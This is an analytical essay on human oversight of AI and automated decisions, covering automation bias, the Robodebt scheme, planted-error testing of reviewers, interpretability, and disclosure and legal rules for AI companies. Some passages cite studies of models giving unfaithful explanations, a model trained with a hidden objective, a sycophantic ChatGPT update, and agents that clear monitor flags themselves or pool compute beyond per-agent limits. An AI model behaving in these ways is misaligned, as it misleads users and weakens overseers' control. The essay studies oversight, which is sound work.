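Even a reviewer with enough time may approve a decision she should have stopped. One reason is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The experiment tested whether they placed each sample on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts switched to the AI's side 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

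In 38 of 560 assessments, experts gave up a correct judgment because the AI wrongly contradicted it, and the paper reports this as an automation bias rate of about 7%. But in most of the 560, the experts may have had no chance to show the bias, because the AI was right or agreed with them. If the AI wrongly contradicted a correct expert only 100 times, the rate would be 38%. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seems to have made the estimates less accurate when they occurred.

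Measures of automation bias in other fields can also be ambiguous. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses the rate at which participants agree with the AI. That rate could be high because participants approve everything or because they check carefully and find that the AI is usually right.

In a hiring experiment summarized in *BiasLab* (2026), participants working without AI selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. With recommendations from a racially biased AI, they chose the candidates it favored up to 90% of the time. Although that is the highest figure, it shows that people who would decide fairly on their own may do little to correct a biased system.

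People differ in how readily they follow wrong advice from an AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public did identification tasks with advice from an AI. When the AI was wrong on an easy task, the West Point group followed it less often than the public did. Neither beliefs about AI nor a background in it made a detectable difference. However, in an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI-suggested labels for data, those with more favorable attitudes to AI corrected fewer of its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants also corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra effort. An agency that lets its staff approve a decision with one click but requires a page of reasons to reject it should expect them to correct fewer errors too.

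Laboratory studies may overstate how prone professionals are to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would commit another crime. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fit their jobs. People paid by the task have a reason to hurry, so some of what looks like trust in AI may be lack of interest. But experts can also show automation bias, as the pathologists did.

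Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found it in radiologists and airport screeners. Improving an AI system can therefore make its remaining errors harder to spot. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, 2% of decisions end up wrong. If its error rate falls to 1% and reviewers then catch only half, 0.5% end up wrong. The public is still better off, but reviewers now catch 5 errors per 1,000 decisions instead of 80.

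### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers learn to recognize errors partly by doing the work themselves, and AI can take that practice away. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four centers in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths in the colon that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4% afterward.

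The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. It also measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they noticed the AI's mistakes. But a doctor who has become worse at finding growths is unlikely to be good at noticing one the AI missed. A hospital could preserve the skill by having doctors do some examinations without AI, but if the AI does help, those patients would get a less thorough examination. Laboratories that assign experiments to agents face a similar choice about training junior researchers.

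### Officials who did not stop a benefits system

Officials in charge of Australia's automated Robodebt scheme let its errors continue for years. The system used simple arithmetic, not AI. From 2015 to 2019, the welfare agency looked for overpaid benefits by dividing people's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights.

Averaging gives wrong results for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies, often by contacting employers, but under Robodebt it was largely up to her to prove that she owed nothing.

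Officials were warned about the method both before and after the scheme began. In 2014, government lawyers advised that the law did not allow this use of averaging, and in 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The agency did not appeal the ruling, but it kept using the method on other people until a court challenge in 2019. The next year the government announced refunds of about A$721 million on some 470,000 debts, and in 2023 a royal commission concluded that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

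The tribunal had found the error and told the agency, so the failure came at the last step of the formula. More reviewers or a better monitor would have given the same officials more warnings to ignore. The tribunal could cancel the debts that people appealed, but its rulings left the averaging rule in place for everyone else.

### What overseers need, and the charge of "humanwashing"

A seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science center, brought together researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law in 2025 to work out when oversight is effective. Their framework, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out, has three conditions for monitoring a system and two for intervening:

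- The information that would reveal a problem is available to the overseers in time.
- They can pick it out from everything else on the screen.
- They interpret it correctly.
- They are able to act, which takes authority, skill and willingness.
- An intervention exists that would address the risk at a bearable cost in time, effort and money.

The officials behind Robodebt had the information and the authority, so of the items on this list, they most likely lacked willingness. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish correcting single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which somebody looks at many cases together and changes the system. The tribunal corrected single outputs in Robodebt, but the scheme had no systemic oversight.

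The group applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two people with formal responsibility could each leave the job to the other. This suggests the template helps organizations find gaps on paper, but the group did not test whether organizations that use it make fewer errors.

Many organizations do much less than the framework calls for. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accuse developers and commentators of using the phrase "human in the loop" to make systems sound safe, much as companies use "greenwashing" to seem environmentally friendly. They build on Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms assume people can do the job, though the evidence suggests otherwise. Under such policies, an agency can adopt a flawed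 algorithm, point to the official who signs off on it, and escape blame for the harm.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has and whether anyone has evidence for it. If there is no evident effect, they think humanwashing is likely. But a reviewer whose effect nobody has measured could still be a good one. Override rates do not show whether a reviewer is good either. A reviewer who changes 2% of decisions may be careless, or the system may be wrong only 2% of the time. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing which decisions are wrong.

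### Planting errors to test reviewers

A seeded-flaw test measures how many errors a review process catches by planting known errors among real cases. If a benefits agency planted 1,000 wrong decisions and its staff corrected 46, it would learn that the whole process caught 4.6% of them. It could also estimate the catch rate for each step by tracing where the other 954 were missed. The agency would have to remove the planted decisions before they affected a claimant, and it could test only for kinds of error that somebody had thought of.

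Airports have long done this with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners learn at once whether they caught a planted item. In the European Union, those whose hit rate falls too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Planted cases may also improve detection. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary trials. The students missed fewer of these rare targets when the session also included 50 extra trials with feedback, most of which contained a T. In a later experiment, students searched for both T and O, and the benefit depended on how often the planted letter matched the one they were looking for. Eye tracking showed that the benefit came from looking more readily toward shapes like the planted ones, not from inspecting more of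 the letters. Reviewers at an agency that planted only arithmetic mistakes might therefore get better at finding those mistakes but continue to miss unfair decisions.

AI companies have begun to use such tests on their automated monitors. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Apollo Research planted failures in real records of agents' work to see which ones Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors would miss. No company has published a similar test of the people who read the flags. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing authorization the same way, by planting flawed proposals and counting how many the decision-makers reject. This would directly measure rubber-stamping, but a company makes few decisions of this size and could not plant many fakes without its executives noticing.

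### When reviewers suspect a test

A planted error measures ordinary performance only if the reviewer takes it for a real case. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 X-ray images with planted threats from their own airport for realism. About a third looked artificial in some way or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at this airport had caught 88% of planted items. If they caught all of the unconvincing third, they caught about 82% of the rest.

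Medical laboratories show how much performance on a test can differ from routine work. In the United States, laboratories that perform certain regulated tests must regularly analyze samples whose correct values only the test provider knows. Under CMS's *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements*, they must treat these samples exactly like patients' samples, with the same method and number of measurements. But the samples usually arrive labeled as tests, so laboratories may be tempted to take more care with them. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* mentions laboratories that measure a test sample several times and report the average. Averaging four measurements halves the random error, so the test result looks more precise than any result a patient would receive.

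In *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001), up to 42 laboratories received the same blood samples twice, once openly as a test and once disguised as routine patient samples. Their results were unacceptable for 4.5% of the open samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones. In the first phase, seven of 22 laboratories passed the open test but would have failed the disguised one. An inspector who relied on the open test would have underestimated the rate of unacceptable results by a factor of about four, although Parsons and colleagues thought most of the differences were too small to matter clinically.

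Disguising a test solves only part of the problem, because the test also has to be hard enough. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) examines tests for experts who judge whether two bullets came from the same gun. Error rates on these tests are usually 1% or less, and the head of the main test provider has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. One test in 2023 included three bullets that resembled the sample but came from another gun. About 19% of the answers for these bullets were false matches. Roughly half were "inconclusive", and without those, 37% of the answers were wrong. The error rate therefore depends on which cases a test includes and whether inconclusive answers count.

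The Houston Forensic Science Center has shown that disguised tests can work in practice. Its quality staff send invented cases through the normal process in fields from toxicology to fingerprints (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, 2019). An organization that reviews AI decisions could do this with less effort, since it can copy a real file and change one fact. Even 50 planted cases would give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch them. If they catch 30, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%.

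### The case for dropping human review

A reviewer can turn a right decision into a wrong one as well as the reverse. Review improves accuracy only when the errors it corrects outnumber those it introduces. If e is the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct decisions that she spoils, that means

c × e > w × (1 − e)

Suppose she corrects 40% of the errors, whatever the quality of the AI.

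| AI's error rate | Errors she corrects per 1,000 decisions | Share of right decisions she can spoil before review does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 10% |
| 5% | 20 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 4 | 0.4% |

A reviewer who wrongly overrules 3% of good decisions improves the first system's results but worsens those of the other two. If reviewers also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, they can wrongly overrule even fewer good decisions before review does more harm than good.

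Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of more than a hundred experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Adding the AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people lowered the result when the AI was better.

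The comparison does not support Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. If people are right 85% of the time, the AI 95% and the two together 93%, the combination does worse than the AI alone but much better than people alone. These figures support removing the human reviewer rather than going back to human decisions.

Later studies suggest that how work is divided between people and AI matters more than whether a person takes part. When the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* changed their answers, they lost slightly more correct answers than they gained. In *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen using information from AI interviews passed the last interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen through résumé screening. The study supports using AI to gather information, but it did not compare hiring with and without a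 human reviewer.

Some evidence favors people over AI. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared methods of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. Lists that recruiters compiled by searching the database themselves were fairer by gender than lists from the AI alone, and more deliberation made the recruiters' lists fairer still. A system can therefore be better at predicting who will pass an interview but worse by another standard the employer cares about.

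People can also undo a standard that the system was meant to serve. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) models an employment service whose leaders choose an algorithm while local officials make the final decisions. Suppose the leaders want half of 200 training places to go to women, and the algorithm meets this target in its recommendations for 1,000 job seekers. Officials may change only 5% of the recommendations, or 50. If they take places from 25 women and give them to 25 men, women's share falls from 50% to 37.5%. The leaders then no longer control the policy, whether the officials have good reasons in each case or share a prejudice.

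### Why people may want a person anyway

Human review has purposes besides accuracy. It lets people contest a decision, makes someone accountable for it, and can persuade those who lose that the process was legitimate.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, measured how much applicants care about this. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal, a human option from the start or an independent bias audit.

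| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that an applicant chooses it |
|---|---|
| Cut wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| Involve a human in the decision | 27.2 points |
| Offer human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Offer a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Explain the decision | 12.8 points |
| Add an independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

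The applicants gave human involvement about as much weight as saving two in ten qualified people from a wrongful rejection. The value they placed on an appeal hardly changed when the system made more mistakes, although it should have risen if they valued appeals only for correcting mistakes. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people value such procedures partly for their own sake.

The choices were hypothetical, and the applicants did not learn how often a re-review would succeed. Some may have assumed that a person would notice something in their application that error rates don't capture. An employer who used this result to justify keeping a worse process would also reject a much larger number of qualified people, most of whom would never know. And if an official who approves everything is enough to reassure applicants, their preference creates an incentive for humanwashing. A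 person can make a decision legitimate only if she can change it, so this argument supports meaningful involvement but not a mere sign-off.

### Where each side is right

The accuracy argument is decisive when an organization can check the results, the AI has proved better than its reviewers, and nobody is owed a personal answer. Examples include sorting spam and searching a large library of molecules for those likely to bind to a protein. Reading every output would take time and might make the results worse. The organization would learn more about whether the system still works by using disguised tests and checking random samples.

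The legitimacy argument should take priority where the state or an employer imposes a serious loss on someone, as in decisions about parole, benefits and dismissal. An AI with a low error rate will still be wrong about some people, and they may know facts that are missing from their files. Officials can review appeals instead of approving every decision, which directs their effort to cases where someone has a reason to object. The system can approve favorable decisions with little review. But many people do not appeal, and Robodebt shows that successful appeals can leave a bad rule in place. The agency therefore also needs someone who looks for patterns in the appeals and can suspend the system.

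Medicine falls between the two. Most of all, patients want the right diagnosis, and if AI alone eventually proves better at reading a type of scan, it will be hard to justify having doctors routinely reread those scans. But patients also need someone who can discuss treatment with them and take responsibility for mistakes, and a doctor can do both without overruling the AI's reading.

When funders choose research projects, neither human reviewers nor AI can be shown to be more accurate, because funders seldom learn what the rejected projects would have achieved. A funder can plant a proposal with a faulty statistical method to test who notices the error, but it can't run the same kind of test for proposals that will open up a new field, because it doesn't know in advance which ones will.

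## What would make the direction visible to outsiders

A funder that cannot test its reviewers on unusual proposals can still let outsiders look for a pattern in the proposals it rejects. Their findings would depend on what the funder publishes, and the same is true of a government agency or an AI company. Disclosure can range from explaining a single output of one model to showing how an organization divides its decisions between people and AI.

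### Explaining a single output

Many explanation methods change the input and check whether the output changes. Suppose a bank's network rejects a loan application, and the bank finds that the network would have approved it if the applicant had earned €3,000 more a year. This finding, called a counterfactual explanation, gives the applicant something to dispute or work toward, but she learns nothing from it about how the network treats other people.

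Other methods are meant to highlight the parts of the input that most affected the output, such as regions of a scan or words in a proposal. The highlights can look convincing even when they don't reflect what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned. Some popular methods still highlighted nearly the same parts of a photograph, mostly the edges of objects.

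Language models can also explain themselves, and AI agents leave long written records of their work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) suggests that these records make an agent's work easier to audit than a person's, but warns that models can rationalize after the fact. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving models sample questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

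### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to describe the computation a model performs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network roughly estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one. Anyone relying on that explanation would have misunderstood how the model computed the sum.

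Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each picture covered a single prompt. Outsiders usually have much less access than these researchers had. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, as any customer can, failed.

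Better interpretability would help an inspector who has the model's weights, and it might one day reveal that a screening model penalizes unfamiliar topics. But even perfect interpretability would not show what a company plans to train next, because the network does not contain that plan.

### How good explanations can leave a direction hidden

Suppose a foundation awards 100 grants a year and uses a neural network to rank 500 proposals. Some proposals reuse large existing datasets and others involve fieldwork. Every rejected applicant gets an accurate explanation, for example, that the proposal had no earlier data to justify its sample size.

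| | Applications, year 1 | Grants, year 1 | Applications, year 4 | Grants, year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data | 250 | 75 | 400 | 90 |
| Fieldwork | 250 | 25 | 100 | 10 |

Fieldwork proposals have a 10% chance of success in both years, but their share of the grants has fallen from 25% to 10% because many fieldworkers have stopped applying. Someone who compared only success rates might even conclude that the foundation has become fairer, because the rate for projects that use existing data has dropped from 30% to 22.5%.

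The counts in the table show the change, and the foundation could publish them without disclosing anything about its network. Outsiders could then see what to ask about, although the counts would not prove that the network caused the change. Someone who read all 400 rejection letters from year 4 would not discover the change, because researchers who never applied got no letter.

### Documents that state how a model should behave

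OpenAI has published a Model Spec, and Anthropic a constitution for Claude, describing how they want their models to behave, for example when a user's instructions conflict with the developer's. These documents help outsiders tell whether a model's behavior is intended or a fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, then withdrew it within days. The Model Spec already had a rule against flattery, so critics could judge the update by OpenAI's own standard.

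A document of this kind contains only what somebody thought to write down. Claude's consistent defaults in the farming trial probably did not come from a written rule about how to measure a harvest. Outsiders can find such defaults only by running a model many times on the same task and counting its choices. They can do this without the company's help if they can pay for the runs.

### Public registers of government algorithms

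Some governments list the algorithms they use in a public register. An entry typically gives the system's purpose, the agency responsible, the data, the method and the part people play. If an entry for Australia's Robodebt scheme had described how the agency averaged annual income, a welfare lawyer could have spotted the flaw before meeting any clients.

AI registers tend to be badly incomplete. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organizations about their AI and learned of 433 systems. Only 5% were in the national register, which was not compulsory. Britain made registration compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025.

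A register's usefulness also depends on who decides what belongs in it. The California Legislature has required an inventory of all "high-risk automated decision systems" that state agencies use or plan to use. The agencies classified their own systems, and in 2025 the state's technology department reported that none of nearly 200 agencies had a high-risk one. But the news outlet CalMatters pointed out that the state's prisons used software to estimate whether people would commit another crime.

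A complete register could still show how many agencies depend on the same model and therefore share its errors and preferences, which explanations of single decisions cannot show. It would reveal little about the direction of AI itself, because the research that determines that direction takes place inside companies.

### Measuring what a company has delegated

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI companies that automate their own research. They want to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap, for example when agents produce more code than people can check, or narrow it by giving reviewers better tools. Because no single metric captures the gap, Chan and colleagues recommend reading several together. For instance, growing use of AI in important decisions would be more worrying if defects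 in AI-generated work were also rising.

One metric is a survey of how AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run. Staff would report whether AI generated the options people chose from, and whether people adopted its recommendations with little change. These questions address the influence a proposer has over an approver, but the answers would probably understate it, since the analysts in the farming trial seldom mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

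Pistillo and colleagues extend this work with measures for a reporting standard that a US government center would develop. Four of them concern how far agents can act without people:

| What a company would report | What an outsider would learn | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Automation level of each type of task, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy) | Which work people still direct | An average can hide research that AI leads from start to finish |
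| Computing power that agents may use for experiments without asking | How far agents can pursue an idea before a person has to approve it | Many small experiments can add up to a large one |
| Time from an agent's action to a monitor's flag, a person's review and a fix | Whether human review keeps up | Agents that resolve flags themselves shorten the average |
| Every case in which an AI made a decision reserved for people | Whether the company's limits hold | An empty list may mean that nobody noticed |

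The second measure has to cover agents as a group. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. If each could start one experiment a week that used 100 hours on a single chip without approval, together they could use three million chip-hours a week. That would keep nearly 18,000 chips running nonstop without any agent exceeding its limit. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report what groups of agents can do if they coordinate.

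The time from flag to fix also needs to be broken down by whether a person was involved. Suppose monitors raise 100 flags, agents resolve 99 of them in a minute each, and a person takes three days to resolve the last one. The average is 44 minutes, which makes human review look fast. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report separately on flags that agents resolve without a person.

The list of breaches depends on which decisions a company has reserved, so a company that reserves only one decision can easily report no breaches.

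### How an average hides research that AI leads throughout

Two companies might each have four lines of research, and each line might involve four types of task: choosing experiments, writing code, running the experiments and interpreting the results. At each company, AI leads four of the 16 combinations of line and task.

| Line of research | AI-led tasks at company 1 | AI-led tasks at company 2 |
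|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training | Choosing experiments | None |
| Longer memory | Writing code | None |
| Safety testing | Running experiments | None |
| New model designs | Interpreting results | All four |

Both companies would report 25%, which is as ambiguous as Anthropic's 26%. Breaking the figure down by type of task does not distinguish them, because at each company AI leads each type in one of the four lines of research. Only a breakdown by line shows that company 2 has handed the design of new models to AI.

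People at company 2 may still approve the results, but they no longer choose experiments or interpret results in that line of research, so a change of direction there could go further before anyone noticed. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies flag every line of research in which AI leads all the tasks, but Anthropic has published only totals.

### What laws and agreements require

The main rules for developers of the most capable models ("frontier" developers) concern safety. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

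| Rule or agreement | Main disclosures | Who receives them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and reports on new models | The public | In force since January 2026 |
| | Serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use of models | State government | |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework | The public | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
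| | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | State government | |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Safety framework and model reports | The EU's AI Office | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act |
| White House Accord | A roadmap for safety controls | The public | Voluntary, with first deadlines on December 31, 2026 |

SB 53 applies its strictest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers catastrophic risks, which MultiState (2025) summarizes as incidents that injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Research that slowly narrows to a few topics would not meet that definition. The quarterly summaries that companies submit on risk from internal use come closest to addressing delegation, but the law exempts them from public records requests.

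SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and produces evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this design as a response to a dilemma in which early rules may lock in bad policy while late ones leave people exposed. Critics say the evidence is thin. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intent" where verified compliance is needed. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

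California's SB 813, which became law on September 9, 2026, sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors. In November, a state agency recommended going much further. Under its recommendations, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and gain the power to order a shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Pistillo and colleagues note that the agency also recommended mandatory reporting similar to Anthropic's automation levels, which would make the law cover delegation to AI.

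These recommendations need legislation. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after he takes office in January. Legislators introduced several bills on December 7. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, expects one of them, AB 1, to bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been". But Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a draft federal bill, not yet formally introduced in Congress, that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

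In Europe, the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. More detailed safety reports go to the AI Office. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord in September 2026. It had no deadlines until December 3. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce its roadmap. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for safety controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House was considering whether to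 make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed rules largely do not require specific information about delegation. An outsider who read every document these rules make public would learn how companies plan to prevent disasters, but not which research their agents choose.

### Who checks the figures and who can redact them

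Most figures on delegation come from companies reporting on themselves, so their value depends on whether anyone else can check them. Anthropic has gone beyond the eleven-week METR assessment described earlier. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Pistillo and colleagues are therefore recommending a kind of scrutiny that their employer, Apollo, provides.

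METR is in a weaker position than a bank examiner because its access depends on Anthropic's agreement. Bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right to see the bank's records, and the bank cannot end the inspection or black out their findings. But METR publishes its conclusions, while the public seldom sees a bank examiner's report.

METR's earlier assessment shows how much the terms matter. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had also planned to verify how much computing power the company devotes to safety, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, this check was dropped midway. The published estimate covered the speed of the company's research, while the computing figure would have shown something about its direction.

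A government office could hold the unredacted report so someone outside the company could judge whether the redactions were reasonable. Assessors could also state how many passages the company removed, on what grounds, and whether the missing evidence would change a reader's conclusion.

How auditors are paid matters as well as what they can access. The Accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59%. In a randomized trial, other auditors were assigned to factories at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat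 their measurements. Their reports were much more accurate, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Auditing AI is harder because no instrument measures delegation, but a government could make the same three changes.

### Trade secrets

Companies can object that these disclosures would help their rivals. A breakdown of computing power by project would show competitors which ideas a company considers promising. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions. Faster rivals would worry both Anthropic's shareholders and people who want AI development to slow down.

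The objection is stronger for some figures than for others. Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys about productivity as low in sensitivity and data on the use of AI in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive. For the sensitive figures, they suggest confidential reports to government or industry-wide averages.

An industry average could again hide one company's line of research. If five companies let agents allocate 5% of their experimental computing and a sixth lets them allocate 65%, the average is 15%, and the public cannot see how far the sixth company differs from the rest. A regulator with the individual figures could. Publishing those figures after a year would be another compromise, since older figures are less useful to rivals. But AI research moves so fast that the direction may already be hard to change by then.

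Competition is a weak reason for a company to withhold the list of decisions it reserves for people. A rival would gain little from learning, for example, that the chief scientist must approve every large training run.

### Gaming the measures

Once a figure affects a company's reputation or legal position, its staff have a reason to improve the figure instead of what it measures. Company 2 in the earlier example could report its work on new model designs and its safety testing as one line. That line would include tasks that people lead, so the flag would disappear although nobody's work had changed. A company could also add a person who approves every experiment without reading the proposal.

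Fixed definitions would make misleading reports harder to produce. Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks could serve as a common standard, though Pistillo and colleagues note that it leaves out safety decisions such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. Assessors could also pick a few projects at random and trace who made each decision. Even honest companies need such checks, because they may disagree about what counts as a defect or a review. Chan and colleagues warn that one company's "human review" could be a quick glance and another's a detailed audit.

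### Figures that nobody acts on

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody has said what value of these metrics would indicate too much risk. Anthropic has reported several of them without proposing a threshold at which it would limit automation. A legislator who reads that agents lead 26% of a company's research cannot tell whether to be alarmed.

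A threshold is hard to choose without first seeing how the figures vary between companies and over time, so a few years of reporting could be worthwhile even if nobody acts on the early numbers. Crossing a threshold could also trigger an inquiry before a ban. If a company reported a line of research that AI leads throughout, a regulator might send an assessor to find out whether anyone there could still explain the research's aims. That would require an official with the authority to ask, and the voluntary Accord does not create one.

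The figures also need to be useful to people other than regulators. A patients' association can do little with an automation level. If AI companies published what share of their computing they use for medicine, advertising and military work, the association could compare the shares from year to year and take its objections to a legislator or a research funder.

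## Rules that reserve decisions for people

A patients' association that learns how a company uses its computing can object, but it has no say in the decision. Some laws go further than disclosure and require that a person take part in certain decisions or be available to reconsider them. Such a rule has to specify what triggers it and what the person must be able to do. Someone also has to check that organizations comply, and the people the rule protects need a remedy when an organization breaks it.

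### A refused loan

Suppose a bank rejects a woman's online loan application within seconds because a credit agency has given her a low score. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The bank may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorizes it, or she explicitly consents. Even then, she can give her side, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

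The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, because the agency can argue that it only calculated a number, and the bank that its own staff made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, closed much of this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. After a lender refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculates scores. It refused to tell her which facts it had used and how much each counted, citing trade secrets, and said that lenders make the decisions.

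The CJEU ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, identifies this as the difficult step, because it was not obvious that a score could count as a decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU worried that otherwise the applicant would have nobody to ask about the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not know how the score was produced. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority, but the court looked at who had real authority. The same reasoning might cover software that shortlists job applicants, if recruiters never see the people it leaves out.

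The ruling sets no figure for how much influence by a score is too much. If a bank refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, the score plainly determines the outcome. If another bank asks for payslips and refuses 600, its staff may be weighing the other evidence, or they may be following the score unless a customer complains.

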